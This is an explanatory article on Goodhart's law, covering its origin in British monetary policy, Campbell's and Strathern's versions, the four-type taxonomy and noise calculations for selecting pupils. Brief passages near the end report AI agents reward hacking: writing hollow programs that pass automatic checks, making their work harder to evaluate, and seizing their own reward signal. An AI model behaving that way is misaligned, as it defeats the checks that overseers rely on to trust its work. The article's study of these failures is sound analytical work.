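# Goodhart's law and the use of imperfect metrics: how optimisation degrades a measure, and when a weak one stays useful

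## Goals, metrics and what Goodhart's law claims

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it to control an outcome. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who stated a version of it in a 1975 conference paper on monetary policy. Social scientists, managers and machine learning researchers have since applied it to almost any number that people use to judge or steer something, from exam results and crime figures to the scores that AI developers train their systems to raise. Few of these numbers measure exactly what their users want, so anyone who chooses, rewards or trains by one needs some idea of how far they can optimise it before it becomes misleading.

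### A school test

Suppose a school district wants its pupils to learn mathematics and sets them a forty-question test every spring. Learning is the *goal*, which is what the district wants but cannot observe directly. The score is the *metric*, or proxy, which is what it measures instead. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reserves "metric" for a measure that someone uses to make decisions, so a score that nobody acts on is only a measure. If we could put learning and scores on the same scale, a pupil with a score of 70 and learning worth 62 would show a *discrepancy* of 8. Lucky guesses could cause it, and so could a test that omits geometry.

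The district can get higher scores in two ways. *Selection* means choosing among pupils as they already are: the district admits the top scorers to an advanced class, and no pupil knows more or less mathematics as a result. *Intervention* means acting to change the scores, for example by hiring tutors, drilling pupils on old papers or, at worst, altering the marks. A metric can work well for one and badly for the other. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine students who sit two correlated tests and a teacher who trains them in general test-taking skills. Those skills were partly responsible for the correlation, so changing them will probably weaken it. The overall result need not be worse, but anyone who still selects by the score learns less from it.

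*Optimisation pressure* is how hard someone selects or intervenes for a high score. In selection, it can be measured by the number of candidates. Picking the top scorer from 5,000 pupils puts far more pressure on a test than picking the top scorer from 5. Manheim and Garrabrant instead use a threshold c, where the decision-maker keeps only options whose metric M is at least c, and the pressure rises with c. In intervention, the measures are rougher, such as the hours of drill or the size of a bonus that depends on the result. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a *Goodhart effect* when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and metric collapse. A test that never tracked learning is a bad test, but it does not suffer from a Goodhart effect.

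### What Goodhart saw in the money figures

Goodhart met the problem while working at the Bank of England, which had asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could predict the demand for money in Britain, meaning how much money people and firms would hold. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that his 1970 estimates showed a quite stable relationship, both for narrow money (M1) and for £M3, a broader aggregate that included interest-bearing deposits. A colleague, L. D. Price, concluded that equations of this type were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche later re-examined that conclusion in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

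The Bank used Goodhart's result as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending. If interest rates reliably moved the demand for money, the authorities could use them to control money growth and drop the limits. They made this change in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. His equation for £M3 failed within a couple of years of being estimated, although the equation for M1 held.

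Other countries had similar trouble. Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the relationship for the aggregate that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He turned this into a joke about "Goodhart's Law" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. His first-person account of the episode, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

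This evidence is thin, and Goodhart has never claimed otherwise. The same account describes the basis of the law as "just some limited empirical observation". The contrast between £M3 and M1 cannot separate the effect of the Bank's choice of indicator from that of its change of rules, because the two came together. Both measures went through the same oil shock and inflation, but the 1971 reform also encouraged banks to compete for interest-bearing deposits, which directly increased broad money. Some well-placed borrowers may even have found it profitable to take out loans and immediately deposit the money. Critics at the time blamed lax policy.

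The banks' pursuit of market share changed what a given quantity of money meant, without anyone having to falsify a number. Economists call the general point the Lucas critique. When the authorities change how they control something, the people they control change their behaviour, and relationships estimated under the old rules no longer apply. *Goodhart's law* presents the law as containing the core of that critique and adding a point about the authorities themselves, who want to show that they have met the targets they announced and may overlook manipulation they can clearly see.

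### Campbell's law and Strathern's maxim

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view by evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) he argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that the indicator also becomes more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's wording does not cover this second effect, since it concerns only a relationship that stops holding.

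One of Campbell's examples comes from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on each pupil's gain in an achievement test, and they taught the answers to questions from the final test. This made the scores less useful as evidence of learning and took teaching time away from it. Campbell still thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators when teachers taught normally and aimed at general competence.

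Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. The public distrusted the vote counts, despite their elaborate safeguards, and trusted the census, which had few. He thought the public was right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, whereas until recently the census had rarely been used for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the comparison supports the claim that the harm grows as a measure is used more for decisions.

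Campbell presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference. If that version already contained the law, he has priority. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks Campbell probably was first.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Goodhart himself credits her with it. Her paper, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), dealt with the audit of British universities and cites a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. Manheim credits Hoskin with an almost identical line, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

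Strathern's version is easy to remember and much stronger than the original. It drops "tend to" and doesn't account for how much pressure is applied, so any measure that becomes a target is spoiled. Dan Davies, in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, objects that this cannot be literally right. He argues that Goodhart can hardly have opposed targets as such, since he advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the beginning of modern inflation targeting. Davies also argues that a vaccination programme that aims to reduce smallpox cases does not make the number of cases a bad measure of smallpox. On his reading, the law applies to regularities that stand in for something else, but not to a direct count of the outcome one cares about.

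A reader of the essay replied that officials count only the smallpox cases that someone has detected or reported, and can lower that figure by testing less. This seems correct, and it leaves Davies's exemption rather small. Campbell had described how some American police departments, under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, similarly left unsolved complaints out of their records. But Davies's other point, that a target can remain a good measure in some cases, still holds.

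Goodhart has not always included the qualification "tend to" in his law. In the 1997 memoir's version, "whenever a government seeks to rely on" a past regularity, that regularity "will collapse". *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) restores "tend to", and its model shows why the qualification is needed.

In the model, a statistician publishes a formula that predicts an outcome from people's characteristics, as a lender might predict repayment. People want a high prediction and can inflate a characteristic at a cost. If the characteristic has a positive weight β in the formula, inflating it by a raises the prediction by βa and costs (c/2)a². People stop when a little more inflation would cost as much as it gains, at a = β/c, which makes the prediction too high by β²/c. People manipulate a characteristic more as its weight increases, but the change is smooth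 and there is no point at which the formula collapses. Because everyone faces the same costs, everyone's prediction rises by the same amount. A statistician who knows c can therefore subtract β²/c from every prediction, and the formula works as well as it did before the manipulation.

In this model, a public target remains a good measure even though people manipulate it, which is enough to refute the maxim as a universal statement. But everyone bears the cost of manipulation that gains them nothing, and the result depends on that cost being known and uniform. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which people differ and the statistician cannot remove the bias.

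### Three uses of a metric

The school district can use the same test for different purposes. If it only wants to learn how well pupils are doing, it can test a sample and compute an average, with nobody's pay or place depending on the result. The average may still be wrong because the test is poor, but the district's use of it does not make it worse. The Chicago census was used in roughly this way.

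Choosing the options with the highest scores makes the score a less reliable guide, because things other than the quality being measured can also produce high scores. The highest scorer among 5,000 candidates is likely to be both able and lucky. The choice does not change the candidates, provided they did not anticipate it. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of choosing an algorithm by its results on some test inputs, which has no effect on how the algorithm performs.

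A metric usually comes under the most pressure when it is used to reward people or train software, because the people or software then change in response to it. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so makes the number of questions part of the grade. Students will then ask more questions to raise their grades, including questions that get in the way of learning. Software needs no such motive, because training repeatedly adjusts it towards whatever raises the score. The designers' intentions affect the result only as far as the score reflects them.

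This ordering usually holds, but not always. A small prize may degrade a test less than a search through a million candidates does, and a school's average score, first published as information, becomes a reward once parents use it to choose schools.

### The claim about weak metrics

If the harm grows with the pressure, a weak metric, one that tracks its goal only loosely, may stay useful as long as nobody optimises it heavily, but the literature supports this only indirectly. Manheim and Garrabrant write that how much these effects matter depends on how much power someone puts into optimising the proxy. They are especially concerned about AI because it brings more of that power. This doesn't show that a little pressure is harmless, and parts of their paper suggest it isn't. They hold that any inexact metric must diverge from the goal at the extremes. In one of their models, people who know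 the metric beforehand can steer the decision-maker's choices toward their own purposes by applying only weak selection themselves.

The second supporting result comes from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In a mathematical model of incomplete objectives, they prove that a well-chosen incomplete proxy is reliable near the starting state. The proof covers only small moves from that state and only well-chosen proxies. Neither paper states the general claim about weak metrics, which is an inference from results of this kind and could be false in cases they do not cover.

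Goodhart's law is also empty if "heavily optimised" only means "optimised until it stopped being useful", because it is then true by definition. To make the law informative, one has to measure the optimisation pressure separately, as a number of candidates, a threshold or a sum of money, and then see where the goal stops improving. Usefulness also has to be judged against an alternative. A test that overstates the ability of every pupil it picks may still do better than a lottery, which is sometimes the alternative.

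Decisions about how to use a metric follow a rough order, and it makes sense to start with how the metric could fail, because noise and cheating call for different responses. The user can then work out how much selection the metric's noise allows and what matters to the goal but is missing from the score. Those answers help determine how far to optimise and when to stop. Only then can the user sensibly set the *stakes*, the reward or penalty that depends on the score, because stakes give people a reason for *gaming*, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the goal. The last decision is which second measure to keep out of the optimisation as a check. The user has to set that measure aside before acting on the other decisions, because a measure that people have already used for selection, training or pay can no longer provide an independent check.

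## Identifying which of the four failures a metric is open to

A metric can mislead for different reasons, and these can require opposite remedies. If the cause is random noise, the best response is usually to keep choosing the top score but expect a worse result than the score suggests. If the top scores lie outside the range where the metric has been compared with the goal, choosing the top score may be the mistake. Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four causes: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A year later, Manheim and Garrabrant divided all but the regressional type into subtypes and gave most of them a simple model. They do not insist that the list is complete, and several types can affect one metric at once.

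### Regressional: noise in the score

The model is M = G + noise, where M is the metric, G is the goal, and the noise is normally distributed and independent of the goal. Options with the highest scores tend to have positive noise as well as a high G, so the metric is too high for the options that someone picks, even if it is right on average across all of them. Regression to the mean and the winner's curse are older names for effects of this kind.

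The metric is often not on the same scale as the goal. Height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time of Garrabrant's post was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. A scout who signs the tallest 1% of a population gets better players than one who signs people of average height, but not the best 1%.

How serious regressional effects are depends on how far apart two equally good options could score. That gap is zero only if the metric and the goal are the same thing, so nobody can avoid these effects entirely. Garrabrant nevertheless considers them "by far the most benign" of the four, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet. He advises continuing to choose that option while looking for a metric that tracks the goal more closely. Anyone who also needs an accurate forecast of the result should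 correct the score for noise, or estimate the goal from a second measure with independent errors.

The correction usually changes the forecast but not the choice. If every option has the same amount of normally distributed noise, the correction pulls all the scores towards the average and keeps their order. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a case in which it changes the choice too. Suppose the goal has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that almost every value lies between −3 and 3, and the noise is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. One option scores 10.2 and another scores −8.5. The first almost certainly has a goal value of 0.2 and the second a goal value of 1.5, so the option with the much lower score is better. Here, a user who knows how the noise is distributed can recover nearly all the lost information.

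Few users know that much. The correction is a Bayesian estimate that combines the score with prior beliefs about how goal values and errors vary, so it is only as good as those beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant add that in many cases of interest nobody can feasibly compute it.

### Extremal: scores outside the tested range

A metric can track its goal closely among ordinary options and fail among extraordinary ones, which is a different problem from noise. The relationship between height and basketball ability that holds for ordinary people does not extend to someone like Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. His height was due to a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

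Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways in which this happens. In *model insufficiency*, one relationship holds everywhere, but the user has approximated it with a simpler one that is accurate only in the range they have seen. Suppose the true relationship between the goal G and the metric M is G = M − 0.05M², and the user has only seen values of M between 0 and 2. The straight line G = 0.9M fits this range with an error of at most 0.05, which would be hard to notice in most real data. The line predicts a goal of 9 at M = 10 and 18 at M = 20, but the true values are 5 and 0. The goal peaks at M = 10 and falls with every further increase in M. Beyond M = 20, it is lower than at M = 0.

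This example contains no noise, and the metric and goal correlate almost perfectly in the observed range, so a high correlation does not protect against extremal failure. The squared term was always present but too small to notice until someone moved far enough beyond that range.

In a *change of regime*, the relationship between the metric M and the goal G differs on the two sides of some boundary a. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is greater. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate, so the link between measured speed and damage changes at that point. Better data from the ordinary range could in principle expose the curve in the quadratic example, but with a change of regime, no amount of data from below the boundary would reveal what happens above it.

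Garrabrant also gives a geometric example. In a large population of points, the metric M and the goal G follow a correlated normal distribution. To represent a limit on what is feasible, the example excludes every point outside a ball around the centre, leaving only those where M² + G² < r². Suppose we draw k of the remaining points and select the one with the highest M. As k grows, the selected point at first improves on both M and G. But with enough draws it approaches the point in the ball with the highest possible metric, M = r, where G must be 0.

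The reversal can come late. With a correlation of 0.8, variances of 1 before the cut and a ball of radius 5, the expected goal of a point rises with its score until the score reaches about 3.7, where the goal is about 2.7. It then falls to about 2.0 at a score of 4.5 and 0.9 at 4.9. Fewer than one draw in ten thousand scores above 3.7, and finding one point above 4.9 would take tens of trillions of draws. Someone who picks the best of a hundred candidates would almost never reach the scores where the goal falls, but a search procedure that moves directly towards higher scores, as most machine learning does, might reach them quickly.

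*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024), a student project at Stanford, describes a way to detect during training when improving the metric starts to harm the goal. It compares the direction that raises the metric fastest with the direction that raises the goal fastest. A small step on the metric helps the goal if the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees and harms it if the angle is above 90. The project trained a small neural network on ten noisy data points and used its error on separate test data in place of the goal. The angle passed 90 degrees after ten rounds of training, just as the test error began to rise, although the training error kept falling. The method needs some independent way to measure the goal, which users of a metric often lack.

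A metric is at risk of extremal failure if nobody has compared it with the goal among options that score as highly as those now under consideration. Garrabrant's remedy is to choose a high score, but not one so high that it leaves the familiar range. He mentions regularisation, which penalises unusual solutions, and quantilisation, which picks at random from the better part of a trusted set. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) adds that users should move slowly and check against something external before going further, especially once they leave the range of their data. Bayesian correction also works here in principle, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a prior can anticipate the faults of proposals that someone has optimised to look good to that same prior.

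### Causal: raising the score without raising the goal

Causal failure requires someone to act on the world. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Umbrellas and rain are correlated, but only because rain leads people to carry umbrellas. Manheim and Garrabrant sort real cases by the point at which the "regulator", their word for whoever uses the metric, intervenes.

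The regulator may act on a *shared cause* of the metric and the goal. Suppose the metric is M = X + e and the goal is G = X + f, where X, e and f are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the metric and goal have a correlation of 0.5. If the regulator sets X to 3 for everybody, this succeeds in raising the average goal by 3. But the remaining differences in score come only from e, which is independent of the goal, so the correlation drops to zero and the metric no longer helps anyone choose between options.

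An *intermediary* lies on the path from goal to metric. An infection raises the body's temperature, which raises the reading on a thermometer. A drug that brings down the fever produces a healthy reading whether or not the infection has gone. *Metric manipulation* is cruder, and here it would mean cooling the thermometer. Neither intervention has to affect the goal, and both make the reading useless as a sign of it. Manheim and Garrabrant note that if the manipulation is only partial, as when a teacher alters some of the marks, the metric becomes less useful but not useless.

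None of this can happen under pure selection. If a doctor picks out patients with normal readings without treating anyone, those readings came about in the usual way, so the old correlation still applies. It fails for treated patients because the drug changed their readings without acting on the infection. Garrabrant uses this difference as a test. A failure is causal if it disappears when the user only picks out cases that already have high scores.

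Causal mistakes can still do harm when the regulator only selects. In the example with X, e and f, suppose the regulator does not know about X and changes nothing, but happens to choose among candidates who all have the same X. The metric is again worthless, because it has no correlation with the goal within that group. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this close to extremal failure, since the selected group differs from the population in which people observed the correlation. Similarly, if the score depends on both the goal and another factor, that factor adds to the noise if it behaves like ordinary error and otherwise produces an extremal failure.

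The first thing to check is whether the user will change the options or only choose among them. If the user will change them, the next is whether the change affects the score through its effect on the goal. Garrabrant suggests only choosing among existing options where possible, and otherwise checking that the metric causes the goal before acting on it. In 2017 he thought that people often avoid simple errors of this kind, and he could not think of a good AI example.

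Manheim is less optimistic in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, where he argues that we cannot infer causes well even from randomised trials unless they test every combination of factors. People who kill birds to protect a crop may not know that the birds were also eating other pests, and nobody with the same incomplete knowledge can warn them. He also claims that working out causal structure is computationally intractable, but when a commenter asked in what sense this was true, he replied that computational complexity was not his field. His practical argument requires only the observation that most people who intervene in schools, markets or ecosystems have a poor idea of what causes what.

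### Adversarial: other people's goals

The first three types can occur when only one party is acting. In the adversarial type, another party with different goals causes the failure. That party need not be hostile. The British banks that competed for deposits after 1971 wanted business and had no interest in Goodhart's equation for £M3, but their competition broke it.

Manheim and Garrabrant's first subtype is *adversarial misalignment*, in which an agent knows what the regulator will select for and makes its own selection in advance. They model it with M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A·X, where M is a metric, G is a goal, the subscripts R and A denote the regulator and the agent, and X is the part of the regulator's metric unrelated to the regulator's goal.

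Suppose a school district admits the top scorers in a mathematics test to an advanced class. The district's goal, G_R, is learning, and X is exam technique, which is either good (+1) or poor (−1). A tutoring company chooses which pupils to enter and wants its best customers to fill the class, so its goal, G_A, is how much a family spends on tutoring relative to the average. The company enters pupils for whom G_A·X is high. These are big spenders with good technique and small spenders with poor technique, for whom both factors are negative. As a group, the entrants need not look like the company's best customers. The district's threshold then removes mostly the pupils with poor technique, who are the small spenders, and leaves the big spenders. Weak selection by an agent can therefore be enough, because the district's own selection removes most of the pupils the agent doesn't want.

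In this model, G_A and M_A are uncorrelated across the whole population only if the mean of X, µ, is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant say this holds for a normal X with any mean, but if X and G_A are independent, the covariance of G_A and M_A is µ times the variance of G_A. The mechanism still works, because the regulator's threshold raises the average of X among those who pass, and that higher average creates the correlation.

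The second subtype is the *cobra effect*, in which the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. The reward changes the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M_R, so the agent wants a high score in addition to what it wanted before. In the normal cobra effect, the agent changes some cause of the metric that had never varied or that nobody had noticed. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects, and selecting hard makes the noise worse or pushes the regulator's metric into an untested range.

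The name comes from a story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the events "supposed", and The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) also found little historical evidence for them. The most detailed account is the Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. Madras did pay for dead snakes from 1872. In May 1873, after spending £15,728 in a year, it halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. That September, a newspaper repeated an allegation of breeding but questioned it in the same sentence. In 1877 the Bombay government declined to raise its rewards partly because people might breed snakes, but it cited no case. Ten years later the Bombay Natural History Society told the government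 that breeding for the reward was "highly improbable", because its secretary had never heard of cobras breeding in captivity.

The Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Someone may still have bred snakes for money, but the story is not evidence that bounties backfire. Bounties can backfire even if the story is false. When officials in colonial Hanoi paid for rat tails, they began to notice live rats with no tails.

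To look for adversarial failure, a user can ask who knows or could guess the metric and what they would gain from a high score. Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine, before announcing the metric, how they would cheat. Garrabrant suggests keeping the metric secret, though he does not expect this to work against a superintelligent adversary. He also suggests choosing a metric so simple, and optimising it so hard, that adversaries have no room to add anything, but warns that this "is not a good plan".

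Manheim's later, longer list includes choosing the metric after people have acted, setting its weights at random, combining several measures and adding human judgement. Each has a drawback. People work out a secret metric by seeing who gets rewarded, so secrecy works best when the user replaces the metric after each use, as schools do with exam questions. People tend to see random weights and retrospective choices as unfair. Extra measures help only if cheats can't exploit them all in the same way. For example, adding a science test to a mathematics test doesn't stop pupils from copying.

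### One disappointing class, four explanations

The school district admits the top fifty scorers on its forty-question test to an advanced class. By December, the teachers report that these pupils know less mathematics than their scores suggested. Any of the four failures could explain this.

If the cause is noise, the pupils will do somewhat worse on a new version of the test, and the drop will be about the same for top scorers from every school. Perhaps their average falls from 37 to 34. The district should admit the same pupils next year but plan lessons for a class that averages 34.

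The test may also be too easy for them. Its maximum score is 40, and pupils near it can differ greatly in ability while their scores differ only by a careless slip or two. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* gives the similar example of a camera that has reached its maximum brightness, after which any change in the reading is random. Even if scores between 10 and 35 predict later work well, the district can check whether scores between 36 and 40 predict anything about it. If they don't, the test needs harder questions, because retesting with an equally easy paper would not help.

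A causal failure would result from something the district itself did. It may have drilled every class on old papers, which raised the scores without teaching much mathematics. To test this, it could drill a random half of the classes and ask teachers who do not know which classes were drilled to judge the pupils' mathematics. If only the scores improve, the drill is a waste of time. If the pupils' mathematics improves too, the drill is good teaching, although the test may now be less useful for picking out the strongest pupils.

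Finally, other people may have manipulated the scores. If the district pays schools a bonus for their results, a head teacher can give out the answers, which is a normal cobra effect, or ask weak pupils to stay at home on test day, which is a non-causal one. Both leave different evidence from noise. If answers were leaked, scores on a fresh test should drop sharply in a few classes and hardly at all elsewhere. If pupils stayed at home, the attendance register shows their absences.

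A district that misidentifies the failure wastes its effort on the wrong remedy. For example, locking up the question papers does nothing about a ceiling on scores, and harder questions will not stop a head teacher from handing out the answers.

### How much pressure each type needs

The claim about weak metrics depends partly on whether a failure grows with optimisation pressure or can appear as soon as optimisation begins. Regressional failure grows steadily. Picking the better of two options already favours lucky ones a little, and picking the best of a million favours them much more. Extremal failure also depends on pressure but gives less warning. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a user who optimises weakly may see no sign of a breakdown, and then face quite different conditions after a small increase in pressure.

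Causal failure can occur under even slight pressure. A teacher who changes one mark makes that mark worthless, and the fever drug makes the temperature reading unreliable from the first dose. More pressure can make things worse, since an extreme intervention may achieve less than a moderate one. But Manheim argues that the danger begins as soon as a regulator is free to act on a complex system, however gently it acts.

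Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rough order in which the types appear as optimisation becomes more powerful: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. Putting adversarial last looks inconsistent with the tutoring company, which needed very little power. This seems to be because *Embedded Agency* is mostly concerned with adversaries that an AI system's own search produces. A rich enough space of programs is bound to include some that pursue their own goals, but only a powerful enough search will find them. In a school or a market, intelligent adversaries are already present and only have to learn what the metric is.

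Using a weak metric lightly protects well against noise and untested extremes. It protects much less against a badly chosen intervention, and it helps against people who want a high score only to the extent that it also gives them less to gain.

### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a 2019 post, argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. Suppose taller players are better on average at every height. Then height is as good a guide among tall players as among short ones, and no regularity has collapsed. The scout misses the best player simply because height is an imperfect measure, which is obvious even to people who have never heard of Goodhart. The post suggests reserving the name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable error.

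This is historically accurate. Garrabrant calls the adversarial type the primary mechanism behind the original law, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what earlier writers discussed. But if a collapsing correlation counts as a Goodhart effect, as it does for them, there is a stronger case for including the regressional type than the post suggests.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that if goal and noise are both normal, and the goal varies more than the noise, the correlation between metric and goal among options scoring above a threshold falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The average goal still keeps rising, a result the paper calls "benign". For example, if the goal has a standard deviation of 2 and independent noise has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.89 across all options, 0.56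 among those that score more than two standard deviations above the average, and 0.40 among those more than four above. The average goal in these three groups is 0, 4.2 and 7.6.

The post mentions that correlations fall when the range narrows, but says Garrabrant probably did not have this in mind. Both sides have a point. Narrowing the range does not change the average goal value at a given score, so someone who only wants a good option can keep using the score. But the score becomes worse at ranking the remaining options, so it is much less useful for ordering a shortlist than the original correlation suggests. Whether the effect is "benign" also depends on how the errors are distributed, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* warns that the reassuring account is "a little too rosy" when they do not follow a normal curve.

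The same post criticises "adversarial" as too broad. It would separate, for example, incentives that give the highest reward to the wrong outcome from incentives that are wrong only in places. A tax of 10% on incomes up to 50,000, and 15% on the whole of any higher income, is wrong only in places. Someone who earns 50,000 keeps 45,000, while someone who earns one unit more keeps about 42,500. Higher earnings may still be the right target, but people near the boundary have no financial reason to earn slightly more than 50,000.

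*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proposes another division. In the Goodhart regime, an AI agent shifts effort from things the evaluation does not cover to things it does, and better evaluation helps. In the Campbell regime, the agent also makes its work harder to evaluate, possibly faster than the evaluator can improve. The paper offers the Campbell regime as conjecture, but the distinction is useful because the usual remedy of measuring more could fail there.

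*A Model of Goodhart's Law* goes further and removes "adversarial" from the list of mechanisms, because an adversary can exploit any of the other three. It separates the mechanism from how it comes about, whether by honest optimisation or deliberate exploitation. Manheim comes close to agreeing. In a comment on the 2019 post, he wrote that every failure involving several agents is really a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The 2018 paper also describes agents as working through the earlier types. It therefore seems best to ask of any metric both how its link to the goal could break and whether anyone stands to gain from breaking it.

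This also answers most of the remaining objection, that nobody can show the four types are exclusive and complete because the adversarial type refers to agents while the others have statistical definitions. The types are not exclusive. Demski and Garrabrant cannot decide whether an AI system that seizes control of its own reward signal is an extremal case, a causal one or a fifth type. The 2019 post's author had by then more or less accepted the mixture of definitions as the best anyone could realistically do.

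When categories are loose, people start using their names to mean different things. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the four categories to AI agents that write software, and defines regressional failure as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure, which is close to the definition of any Goodhart effect. In 2,243 recorded runs, agents wrote hollow programs that passed the automatic checks, and the paper classes these runs as extremal failures. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, many of them would probably be metric manipulation, since the agent raised the score without doing the work. The label matters because the remedy for an extremal failure is to optimise less, which may not help when an agent can write a hollow program on its first attempt.

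## Calculating how much selection a noisy metric can bear

Users of a metric can calculate in advance how much random noise will worsen their selections if they know the typical size of the errors and how often extreme ones occur. The typical size is fairly easy to estimate. The frequency of extreme errors is much harder to estimate, and whether selecting harder helps at all can depend on it.

### A weak test and one scholarship

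Suppose the school district gives a scholarship to the pupil with the highest test score. The score is M = G + ξ, where G is learning and ξ is the discrepancy, all measured in points above or below the average pupil. G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 3. Scores then have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation with learning is 1/√4 = 0.5. The score is a weak metric because three quarters of its variance is noise.

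A pupil's expected learning is the score multiplied by the share of its variance that comes from learning:

E[G | M] = M × 1/(1 + 3) = M/4

The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Scores here have a standard deviation of 2, so the winner among 10 pupils scores about 3.1 on average and has expected learning of about 0.77. The average winning score rises to about 5.0 among 100 pupils and 6.5 among 1,000, with expected learning of about 1.25 and 1.62. The author calculated all figures for the scholarship, here and below.

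The score overstates the winner's learning by 2.3 points with 10 pupils and by 4.9 with 1,000, but the winner's learning still rises with every pupil the district adds. With 10, 100 and 1,000 pupils, a perfect test would find winners worth 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. The weak test delivers half as much because its correlation with learning is 0.5. The district needs nearly 600 pupils to do as well with this test as it would with a perfect test and ten pupils. It should discount the winning score, and it may stop selecting because testing costs money, but normally distributed noise alone never gives it a reason to stop.

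### Ranking the pupils near the top

The test is much less useful for ranking pupils within a shortlist. Its correlation with learning is 0.5 across all pupils, but about 0.23 within the top tenth by score and about 0.18 within the top hundredth.

Scores in the top tenth have a variance of about 0.7, compared with 4 among all pupils, but the variance in learning that scores don't explain is still 0.75. A pupil who scores one point more than another has about a 58% chance of having learned more, whether both are average or both are near the top. Gaps of several points are common among all pupils but rare among the top scorers.

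El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with a normal goal and normal noise this correlation falls to zero as selection becomes harder, but extremely slowly. Let ε be the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal, and α the fraction of options selected. For very small α, the correlation is approximately

1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π))

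The formula describes a limit and is inaccurate for ordinary shortlists. With ε = √3, as in the scholarship test, it gives 0.52 for the top tenth and 0.25 for the top hundredth, both of which are too high.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that a user is "essentially fine" as long as α stays above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). For the scholarship test that is 85%, so the district could reject only the bottom 15% of pupils. The remaining pupils' learning averages 0.14, compared with 1.33 in the top 1%. A falling correlation is therefore a poor reason to stop selecting more strictly, unless the district needs a ranking. Majka and El-Mhamdi's proof that this kind of case is benign assumes that the goal varies more than the noise. The scholarship test violates that assumption, but expected learning is still M/4, so it rises with the score at every level.

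### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the tendency for the highest-scoring option to be overestimated. They studied decision analysts who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate.

The proof is short and does not require normal errors. Let V be an estimate and μ a true value, let i be the option with the highest estimate, and let j be the option that is really best. Then μᵢ is at most μⱼ, and Vᵢ is at least Vⱼ, so

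Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The last term averages zero, because which option is really best does not depend on the estimates. The first term is the disappointment, so its average cannot be negative.

If all the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce it, to 1.33 in the scholarship example with ten pupils. The bias is still substantial when options differ quite clearly. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. Their paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, but their 2007 correction raised it to 0.54 after a reader found an error in the simulation.

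Shared errors matter less. If an unusually easy paper raises every pupil's score by the same amount, it does not help any one pupil win. The winner's score is too high, but selection has not added to the error.

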